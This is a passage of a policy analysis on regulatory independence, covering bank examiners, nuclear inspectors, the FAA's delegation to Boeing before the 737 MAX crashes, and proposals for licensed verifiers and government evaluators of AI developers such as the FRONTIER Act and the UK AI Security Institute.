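The effect is −0.20 for a supervisor with an average attachment to the profession, −0.37 for one whose attachment is one standard deviation below average, and almost zero (−0.03) for one whose attachment is one standard deviation above. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend building up the profession through introductory courses, further training and professional associations, rather than trying to keep supervisors away from the industry.

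The pattern is what Kwak would predict, but the study did not measure leniency. A supervisor could complete every assigned duty and still go easy on a bank. The performance scores also correlated only weakly (0.17) with respondents' formal yearly evaluations. The simple correlation between sector identification and performance was close to zero, and the negative effect appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how strongly people identified with their employer and profession. The adjustment is sensible, since some people identify with every group they belong to, but it makes the finding less secure.

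Veltrop and de Haan also argue that their results do not support rotation, because they found that time at the agency did not affect how much supervisors identified with the sector. But in their own regression table, supervisors with longer service identified with the industry slightly more (a statistically significant coefficient of 0.14). They also measured years at the agency, not years assigned to one company, so their survey cannot show whether moving people between companies helps. Their result is in some tension with the research on SEC filing reviewers, in which people hired from industry lost their bias over several years. However, the SEC research examined reviewers' decisions, while the Dutch survey measured feelings, and supervisors may well continue to identify with an industry after those feelings stop affecting their decisions.

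### David Beim's review of the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks. It is one of the twelve regional Reserve Banks, whose employees are not federal civil servants. But they earn fixed salaries and exercise public powers, so their experience is still relevant to the question of independence.

In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former investment banker, to find out why the bank had failed to foresee the financial crisis. Beim worked with eight of the bank's senior officers and, according to the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, interviewed dozens of employees. He agreed to keep the results secret in return for free access. His 27-page report became public in 2011, when a commission investigating the crisis released it.

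Beim found that supervisors were too deferential to banks, which made them less forceful in looking for problems and following up. They were also afraid to contradict their superiors, and layers of review weakened their findings until everyone could agree. One manager told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark from the report, and he refused.

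That remark casts doubt on whether rotation works. If a new examiner becomes deferential within three weeks, she must be learning it from colleagues, and moving her to another bank after several years would be far too late to prevent it. Her replacement would learn the same habits from the colleagues already there.

*Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), given to a Senate subcommittee, distinguishes between a strong form of capture, in which a regulator gives companies benefits they want, such as protection from competition, and a weak form, in which it fails to enforce rules they dislike. Beim had found no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's, but he had found a great deal of weak capture. He blamed regulators' hopes of a job at a bank, the career value of agreeing with their bosses, and their dependence on banks for understanding.

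Beim had seen that dependence as a banker. Around 1980 he ran a bank department that was building a business in swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. The New York Fed politely asked him to explain them, and he spent several hours doing so. The officials still had only an elementary understanding compared with the bankers who traded swaps full time. Beim told the senators that a regulator can demand any document it likes, but bankers explain what the figures mean only when the relationship is friendly.

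If this is right, supervisors defer to banks partly to get information from them, and an examiner who understands the business well without the bank's help can be less polite. Beim recommended hiring independent-minded experts, even at the risk of "disruptive personalities", and rewarding staff who contradicted their managers.

### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

In October 2011, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, to join a new group of specialists stationed inside the largest banks. It placed her at Goldman Sachs and dismissed her after seven months. During that time she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica used to reconstruct what had happened.

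In January 2012 Goldman told its supervisors about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander. For a fee, Goldman would hold part of Santander's stake in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which would help Santander announce early that it had met new capital requirements. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, put the fee at $40 million and called the deal "legal but shady". He told his staff that he wanted to keep Goldman nervous. Segarra then found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a statement of no objection from the New York Fed.

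When the team raised the clause, a Goldman executive said it was for the firm's own benefit, and the supervisors moved on. Afterwards one examiner worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. The team discussed a letter that would express concern without requiring action, but it is unclear from the recordings whether anyone sent it.

The examiner's worry about disclosure fits Beim's account of why supervisors defer. Goldman had to answer any question the New York Fed asked, but it had also volunteered information that nobody had known to ask for. The team also had a legal reason for restraint, and respecting the limits of the law is not capture. Silva said the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in" because the counsel did not want the Fed to claim powers it lacked. However, Segarra had also suggested that Goldman might have skipped checks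 against money laundering. That would have given the team firmer legal ground, but her colleagues did not pursue it.

Her main task was to examine how Goldman handled conflicts of interest. Federal Reserve guidance called for a policy that covered the whole bank. After at least 15 meetings, she concluded that Goldman had no such policy. The Goldman executive responsible for conflicts told her that the bank had not defined a conflict of interest. In April 2012 the specialists stationed at other banks agreed that Goldman's policies fell short. In May another member of her team at Goldman pointed out that the bank's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts.

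Silva and his deputy then pressed her to say Goldman had a policy that needed improvement. She offered to submit her finding and let her superiors overrule it, but that did not satisfy them. A week later Silva dismissed her, saying the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability to avoid substituting her own judgment for everyone else's.

The New York Fed says it fired Segarra only for her performance, not for raising concerns about any bank. She sued, and a judge dismissed the case because the facts did not fit the law she relied on, so no court decided who was right. Goldman says it has long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest and that Segarra had applied for jobs there without success. Two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code of conduct would not have met the guidance.

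The recordings are good evidence of what people said, though Segarra chose when to record and they cover only one team. They partly support both sides. Her manager praised her work but told her that colleagues found her abrasive, and on some tapes she interrupts people, including her bosses. He also advised her to sound less conclusive and to say "definitely" only when others agreed. Beim had described this pressure toward consensus as a cause of weak supervision.

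Silva had worked at the New York Fed since 1992 but had never been an examiner before he took over the Goldman team, so long familiarity with Goldman does not explain what happened. The pressure on Segarra came from her own managers, the institution's lawyers and colleagues who wanted agreement. Of the three threats to independence, the case illustrates the service's own interests at least as much as the industry's influence. Rotating examiners between banks would not have changed Silva's position or Segarra's.

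### How the New York Fed responded

In *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, Dudley (2014) answered the criticism before the same Senate subcommittee as Beim. He said the New York Fed had put more senior people at the largest banks, hired more specialists, and begun to judge examiners partly on their willingness to share their views. The New York Fed still required examiners to move to another institution after three to five years, which he thought gave them enough time to understand a firm without losing their independence.

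Other changes reduced the influence of the person on site. Examination teams spent more time at headquarters, where they could compare notes with colleagues assigned to other banks. A committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve System made the most important decisions about the 15 largest institutions, and only three of its 16 members came from New York. Supervisors also put the big banks through the same tests side by side, so a team that had grown used to one bank's habits could compare them with its rivals'.

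Dudley also pointed to 36 public enforcement actions since 2009 against institutions the New York Fed supervised, with $1.2 billion in fines. These figures are hard to interpret because the crisis had exposed an unusual amount of wrongdoing and he gave no comparable figures for earlier years.

The senators were not reassured. According to the New York Times' *New York Fed Is Criticized on Oversight* (2014), Elizabeth Warren told Dudley to fix the problem "or we need to get someone who will." Beim disagreed with Dudley about the committee: he wanted junior officers to have more authority and thought moving decisions to Washington was a mistake.

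Both positions have merit. A distant committee has no personal ties to Goldman, but it knows the bank only through reports from the examiners stationed there, and the examiners' managers may have softened those reports. Central control protects against an examiner who is too friendly with the bank, but it does little to help one whose superiors overrule her. Three years later, the congressional auditors at GAO reported in *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) that the Federal Reserve had still not finished its system for managing risks such as regulatory capture in the supervision of the largest banks.

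### The one-year rule for senior bank examiners

In 2004, Congress barred senior examiners from taking paid work from a bank they had examined, or from certain related companies, for a year after leaving the regulator. The Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) explains that the ban covers work as an employee, officer, director or consultant. Unlike most federal rules on later employment, the law bars the job itself. An examiner who breaks the rule can be banned from the industry for up to five years, fined up to $250,000, or both, according to a Federal Reserve supervisory letter.

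The rule applies to someone who served as the bank's senior examiner for at least two of her last twelve months in the job (eCFR, the online code of federal rules). At first it reached very few people, mainly the one "central point of contact" at each large institution. The Federal Reserve (2016) extended it to more examiners. *The Board Should Finalize Guidance to Clearly Define Those Considered Senior Examiners*, a 2020 report by the Fed's inspector general, found it unclear which examiners the rule covered.

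The Federal Reserve's 2021 guidance, *SR 21-13 / CA 21-10*, applies the cooling-off rule to examiners in a leadership role who are dedicated to a single institution and expect to spend more than 70 percent of their time on it for at least two consecutive months. An examiner who spends 60 percent of her time on one bank and 40 percent on another falls outside the rule. Some federal employees gave up pay rises to avoid a cooling-off period, so senior examiners might also prefer to divide their time between banks, although nobody has shown that they do.

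The ban covers only the bank an examiner supervised and its related companies, so an examiner at Goldman may go straight to a rival bank she has never supervised. Silva joined the finance company GE Capital in 2013. Beim wanted Congress to close this gap by barring all regulators for three years from working in the industry they had regulated.

Rotation can also shorten the wait under the one-year ban. Suppose an examiner rotates from one bank to another in January and resigns in December. She has spent less than two of her last twelve months at the first bank, so she may take a job there immediately. She has still been away from it for most of a year, which is close to what the ban requires. But an agency cannot count rotation and the ban as two full layers of protection.

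None of this addresses the shared outlook Kwak describes, because an examiner who never plans to leave can still come to think like a banker.

### State and federal examiners at the same banks

The best evidence that the choice of examiner affects the outcome comes from smaller banks. A state-chartered bank has both a state and a federal supervisor. The two have long taken turns examining many of these banks, on a schedule that the rules set in advance. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used this schedule to compare how the two supervisors rated the same bank under the same rules.

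Federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same banks, scoring each from 1, the best, to 5. The calendar sets the turns, so a bank cannot arrange to be examined by the more lenient supervisor in a bad year, and differences between banks do not affect the comparison. Agarwal and his colleagues found that federal supervisors were almost twice as likely as state supervisors to downgrade a bank. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often on their turns. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital when a federal supervisor was in charge.

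States whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal supervisors had more bank failures, and their banks were slower to repay government assistance.

Agarwal and his colleagues found no support for the theory that state officials were protecting their own job prospects. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Even without a bribe or a job offer, an official may hold back from downgrading a bank because she worries that it will reduce lending in her state. That concern may be legitimate, but the failures suggest that it made some supervisors too lenient.

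The study covers agencies that take turns examining a bank, although it is sometimes cited as evidence for rotating individual examiners. It does not test whether an examiner becomes more lenient the longer she stays with a bank. It shows that a second examiner from a different organisation, with different local ties, finds problems that the first one tolerates. Sending another examiner from the same state office might achieve much less.

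### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. These NRC employees work at a plant full time. They check the control room, watch maintenance and tests, read the plant's own reports of faults, and are usually the first federal officials to respond if something goes wrong. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine particular subjects, such as radiation protection.

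Each operating site has had at least two resident inspectors. A second inspector gives the NRC another opinion from someone who knows the plant equally well. Having two also lets the agency replace them one at a time, so a newcomer can learn from a colleague instead of from the operator.

The NRC has limited an inspector's stay at one site to seven years, compared with three to five years at the New York Fed. A nuclear plant takes a long time to learn because it has thousands of components and decades of modifications, and having to move house every few years would make many inspectors quit. But an inspector who settles near a remote plant may have children at school with the managers' children, so the relationships that Kwak describes extend beyond work.

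Federal ethics rules also ban financial ties. NRC employees in many positions, along with their spouses and minor children, may not own shares in companies on a list that includes the owners of nuclear plants. General conflict-of-interest law bars an official from handling matters that affect her own finances or those of a company she is negotiating a job with. These rules are clear and fairly easy to enforce because an auditor can check a share account, but there is no similar record of whom an inspector likes.

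The programme has been under review since May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. In it, he told the NRC to license reactors faster, to reorganise and cut staff in some areas, and to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months. He specifically asked for changes to the Reactor Oversight Process, which determines what inspectors check and how often, to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The two-inspector minimum and the seven-year limit were in force when he signed the order.

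Cuts to inspection would affect independence indirectly. If they left a site with only one resident inspector, she would have no colleague to question her judgment, and her replacement would have to learn the plant from the people who run it. A shorter limit on inspectors' stays would do more harm at such a site, because each move would leave the NRC more dependent on the operator.

### What rotation gains and what it costs

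The most direct test of whether rotation reduces corruption is a laboratory experiment. Abbink (2004), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy*, had students play a company and a public official over repeated rounds. The company could offer the official a payment, which the official could accept or refuse. The official then chose between a neutral decision and one that favoured the company but harmed everyone else in the experiment. An official who accepted the payment could still choose the neutral decision.

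In one version each company kept the same official throughout, and in the other Abbink randomly matched companies with new officials every round. Rotation cut the average bribe by almost half and the frequency of corrupt decisions by about two thirds. Bribery needs trust, since neither side can go to court if the other cheats, and rotation keeps a company and an official from building that trust over repeated meetings.

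This is strong evidence that rotation disrupts an exchange of favours, but bank and nuclear regulators rotate their staff far less often. Inspectors have plenty of time to build trust in three years at a bank or seven at a plant, so rotation is likely to have a smaller effect in practice. The students in the laboratory also had no professional reputation to protect. Most importantly, the officials at the New York Fed were not trading favours for money, and rotating officials does not change what they believe about the industry.

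When examiners rotate, regulators lose knowledge of the companies they oversee. If an examiner needs a year to understand a bank, she spends a third of a three-year posting learning, a fifth of a five-year posting, and a seventh of a seven-year one. A company that knows she will soon leave can also delay until she is gone. The Japanese nuclear regulator before Fukushima was an extreme case, because its generalists moved on before they knew much about reactors. Losing experienced staff seems to matter in simpler work too, since errors fell in the American post office study when fewer employees left.

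Japan's ministry, however, rotated officials between subjects, whereas an examiner who moves from one bank to another keeps most of what she knows about banking. Examiners who rotate within a speciality should therefore lose much less expertise. Apart from any effect on loyalty, rotation also lets them compare banks, so someone who has seen how three banks control a risk can tell when a fourth is doing it badly.

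The right length of a posting probably depends on how much of an inspector's knowledge applies only to that site. Each nuclear plant has its own peculiarities, which is a reason for the NRC's longer limit, while large banks are more alike. No study described here compares three-year with seven-year postings at otherwise similar sites, so both limits rest on judgment.

An agency can also keep the experienced inspector and add someone who does not share her ties. The state and federal examiners do this by taking turns, and the Federal Reserve does it by comparing banks. An agency can also check an examiner's work when she leaves. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, has a process for reviewing departing examiners' files, but GAO's *Bank Supervision* reported that it had not fully implemented the process. Such a review may catch a favour to a future employer,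 but only if the reviewer will record an unwelcome finding and her superiors will let it stand.

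## Boeing and the aviation regulator: checks by people the company pays

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work inside the companies they oversee, but those companies do not employ them. In aircraft certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets the manufacturer's own employees make many of the checks on the agency's behalf. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people and led Congress and several official panels to examine this arrangement. American lawmakers are now considering private checks on AI developers, and under one of the main bills each developer would hire its own checker.

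### How the FAA delegates its work

Before an airline can fly a new model, the manufacturer must show that the design meets the FAA's safety standards. This takes a great many small findings, for example that a bracket will survive a given load. For decades the FAA has let qualified private engineers make such findings, while trying to keep the novel or risky ones for its own staff.

The FAA used to appoint these engineers one by one. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which delegates work to a company as a whole. Boeing received one in 2009 and then chose the engineers itself. Congress changed the rules again after the crashes.

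| | Before 2009 | 2009 to 2021 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the engineer | The FAA | Boeing, under procedures the FAA approved | Boeing chooses, and the FAA must approve each new appointment |
| Who pays | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing |
| Who supervises the checks | An FAA engineer | Boeing managers, whose unit the FAA oversees | Boeing managers, with FAA advisers whom the engineer can consult |

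At the time of the crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees held this authority, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them.

The FAA delegates partly because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone else does, which fits Weber's point that businesses know their own field better than officials do. It also delegates because of the volume of work. GAO reported in 2004 that private designees carried out more than 90 percent of certification activities. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the certification work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

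### How the flight-control software won approval

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if simulator training was necessary.

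The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing wrote software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. A sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if the angle was too steep, MCAS acted without a command from the pilot.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that at least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed how presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition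 to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed.

The FAA first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS much stronger. The new version could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 before, and worked at low speed as well as high speed. It relied on a single sensor. Within hours after Boeing approved the redesign internally, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know about the low-speed version, although some FAA flight-test staff did. Prosecutors later charged the pilot with fraud, alleging that he had misled the agency, and a jury acquitted him in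 2022.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

### Which failures came from delegation

The House committee concluded that the arrangement contained inherent conflicts of interest. Its best evidence is that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had worried about repeated activation and false sensor data, the problems that caused the crashes, and had raised them inside the company but not with the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, 39 percent said they had perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, but an engineer whose manager sets her pay and is trying to meet a delivery date has an obvious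 reason to keep a concern within the company.

Other failures could have happened even with government staff in every post. Because Boeing withheld or played down information, a salaried FAA official approved the change to the manual. One group within the FAA knew that MCAS now worked at low speed but did not make sure that another group knew. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of American and foreign aviation experts, found that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete system. The panel thought that FAA engineers would probably have examined it more closely if they had fully understood it. Delegation made this worse, because the FAA decides which work to keep for itself by judging what is new and risky, and it relied on Boeing's description to make that judgment.

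A third group of failures came from the design and the rules. Boeing made an engineering mistake by letting one sensor control a powerful system. FAA guidance also allowed Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react, as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, pointed out in 2019. Even a fully independent engineer who applied that guidance could have approved the design.

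The FAA's own managers also made serious mistakes. They sided with Boeing and overruled the agency's specialists, who thought the MAX's rudder cables needed better protection from engine debris. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. These managers were career officials on public salaries, so although the case is evidence against relying on company employees, it doesn't show that using publicly paid staff instead would have been enough.

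### The defence of delegation

The transportation secretary appointed an advisory committee after the second crash, and in January 2020 it reported that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA should keep it. Defenders of the system point first to safety. Elwell told senators that deaths per passenger on American commercial flights had fallen by 95 percent in about two decades, during which designees did most of the certification work. American passenger airlines had no major crash between February 2009 and January 2025, although smaller accidents killed people. European regulators also rely on approved manufacturers to check much of their own work.

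The safety record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but it is weaker evidence for the version of delegation used to approve the MAX. Accident rates fell for many reasons, including better engines, cockpit warnings and pilot training. Most of the aircraft in service during those years were also approved under the older system, in which the FAA appointed the engineers and dealt with them directly. The MAX was one of the first Boeing models to go through the company-wide system from the start.

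Expertise is a stronger argument for delegation. If the FAA ended delegation, it would have to recruit thousands of engineers from the industry it oversees, and many would know less about a particular aircraft than the people they replaced. The agency could also end up like the Japanese nuclear regulator before Fukushima, legally independent of day-to-day company pressure but with too little knowledge to contradict the company.

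### The 2020 reform and what Boeing has regained

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each new engineer who acts for it at a manufacturer, and it assigns advisers those engineers can speak to directly. Managers at companies that build airliners face fines if they interfere with the engineers' work. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, and their employees gained whistleblower protection.

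The law's disclosure rules and its limit on delegating critical features address the MAX's problems most directly. It did less about pay. An expert panel set up by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the delegated unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

The FAA also took back Boeing's separate power to issue airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that each finished aircraft matches the approved design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA then limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month.

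In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, and at the end of September it began letting Boeing issue certificates again. Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks so that the FAA could compare the results. Boeing entered 2026 with about half of its certificate work restored, and it still had authority over design findings under the stricter rules of 2020. The alternating schedule, similar to the one state and federal supervisors use to examine banks, gives the FAA a regular check on Boeing's work without requiring staff for all of it.

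### Licensed verifiers for AI developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create a similar role for AI. A new office in the Commerce Department would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess AI developers' safety practices. Developers would have to use one if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Only a handful of companies are likely to meet both thresholds.

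Each of these developers would hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether the company was reducing catastrophic risks enough. Under the bill, the reduction is enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend work on the model.

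The developer would choose a licensed verifier and, since it hires the verifier, would presumably pay it. The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to regulations the government would write within 180 days. Those rules must cover the verifier's sources of income and its audits of its own staff and leaders. The government must also find an applicant independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and revoke the licence if that independence is later compromised.

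The bill has stricter wording for a separate yearly audit, which it requires to check whether developers follow their own published safety plans. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The section on licensed verifiers has no matching ban. Even with a flat fee, the larger problem remains that a developer could hire someone else next time.

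Unlike Boeing's engineers, a verifier's staff would work for a separate organisation, so the developer's managers could not deny them raises or rank them for layoffs. The verifier would also have a legal right to unredacted records and to interviews with the developer's staff, and would have to report any limits on its access. Much of the MAX failure was about information, so this right may matter as much as the rules on payment. But a verifier can ask only for what it suspects exists, and FAA staff did not know to ask about the stronger version of MCAS.

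The bill does relatively little to punish a careless verifier. A licensed verifier could be sued over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. It could lose its licence if models it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix. That exception rewards frank reports. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years before anyone discovered the problem. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were really independent of the industry.

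Trahan revised the bill in November to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois, for example, will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028 by auditors financially independent of them. California has created an official designation for verifiers but does not require developers to use them. By December, Congress was also considering two other major bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares with Trahan's. The MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside AI companies, as the nuclear regulator stations inspectors at plants.

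### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Some companies have already agreed to host evaluators without waiting for a law. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, committed to embedding independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges, including access to models before release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes these commitments and what followed. Anthropic set up an evaluation business with the consulting firm Accenture. Disputes soon arose over what the evaluators could publish, and critics asked whether they would get enough information and time.

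The same month, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and includes safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

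Like bank examiners, evaluators inside a company can learn things that no document would reveal. But bank examiners can legally demand any record, while evaluators working under a voluntary commitment need the company's goodwill even to see its records. The company can also end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot end its supervision.

### The case for private verifiers

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, so that methods can change as models do. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verifier model, adds that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licences of those that did poor work.

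Revoking a verifier's licence could be a more credible threat than revoking Boeing's authority was. The FAA could not withdraw all of Boeing's authority without delaying aircraft that airlines were waiting for, because nobody else could take over the work of 1,500 engineers. If several verifiers have licences, a developer can replace one that loses its licence and continue working. But this requires several good verifiers, and they are in short supply.

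Private bodies can also pay more than the civil service and hire people for a single project. This could determine whether a checker understands the model at all, since a few hundred specialists may matter more in this field than thousands of generalists. And a president cannot dismiss a private verifier's staff for an unwelcome finding, though officials he appoints would control its licence.

### Payment, access and shared outlook

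The main objection is that AI developers would have too much control over the people checking them. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers now largely decide what evaluators examine, who does the work, who pays for it and what the public sees. A legal right of access would change some of this, but it would not change who selects the verifier.

Suppose six developers each pay $10 million a year for a verifier. A verifier with two of these clients loses half its income if one leaves. If a strict report raises the chance of that from 10 to 40 percent, the report costs the verifier an expected $3 million a year, even though the fee did not depend on the result. A verifier could still be strict to protect its reputation or its licence, but the market is so small that its reputation among developers, who are its customers, can matter more than its reputation with the public. Credit rating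 agencies have a similar problem because the banks whose products they rate pay for the ratings.

Evaluators may also share the developers' outlook. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen and others, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of leading AI companies. The two groups often have the same friends and similar ideas about which risks matter. Kwak would expect this to influence evaluators even if a neutral body paid them. Recruiting evaluators from more varied backgrounds might help, but nobody has tested this for AI.

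Verifiers would have their own interests too. Once a law requires developers to buy verification, verifiers have a reason to support that law and to make assessment more elaborate, much as Marx thought officials would defend their own posts. Fathom has promoted the model it designed, and people who work for evaluation organisations helped write the Kalkar paper. Both have a stake in what they argue for, though their arguments may be right.

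Developers also help write the rules. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Stigler would have expected a company to try this, though a company's support for a rule does not show that the rule is bad.

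### A clearinghouse between developer and auditor

One way to stop companies from choosing the auditors they pay is to give that choice to a neutral body. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create one under direct government oversight. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards. Participating developers would pay it a fee, and it would assign an auditor to each audit. Because developers could no longer pick a more lenient auditor, auditors would not risk losing their next job by being strict.

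The proposal is partly a response to recent Supreme Court decisions, which it argues have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. It calls for the government to oversee private auditors because the government can no longer be expected to do the testing neutrally itself. But a president who can influence an agency could also influence a clearinghouse, and through it every auditor's work. The fee is also optional, so a developer that disliked its auditor might stop paying unless a law made membership a condition of releasing a model.

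A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers good evidence that auditors can report more honestly when the companies they check don't choose or pay them. Factories there had to have their pollution measured by private auditors, whom they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, describes a different arrangement for a random half of the factories in the study. The economists assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

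The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not separate the effect of neutral assignment from that of repeated measurements. Both may be harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat had many factories and auditors, while only a few companies build the most capable models and few people can assess them. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions and get a comparable number, but evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. To repeat the evaluators' tests, a government would need its own technical staff who have access to the models and do not want to work for the auditors or the developers.

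## The UK AI Security Institute: specialists hired through exceptions to civil service rules

The British government employs technical staff at its AI Security Institute (AISI) to test leading AI models, often before their developers release them, and to advise ministers on the risks. AISI began as a taskforce in 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. Its researchers earn public salaries, but it has recruited some specialists through exceptions to the open competition that normally fills civil service posts.

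### A research body close to the prime minister

The AI Security Institute compares itself on its website to a startup inside the government. It has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public supercomputers. Its American counterpart has about an eighth of that budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

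AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI, AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the public sector all moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister directly. The Cabinet Office therefore both tests AI models and promotes their use by officials. This conflict of interest is milder than the one at Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima, because AISI doesn't license anything, but a damaging report on a model could still embarrass a department that had adopted it.

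No Act of Parliament fixes AISI's remit, so ministers can change it by announcement. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute and said its work would stay the same. But *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement of the change, also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that after the 2026 reorganisation AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random. There is no evidence here that a minister changed a test result, but AISI would have little protection against a minister who wanted to change its priorities.

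### Access that companies can withdraw

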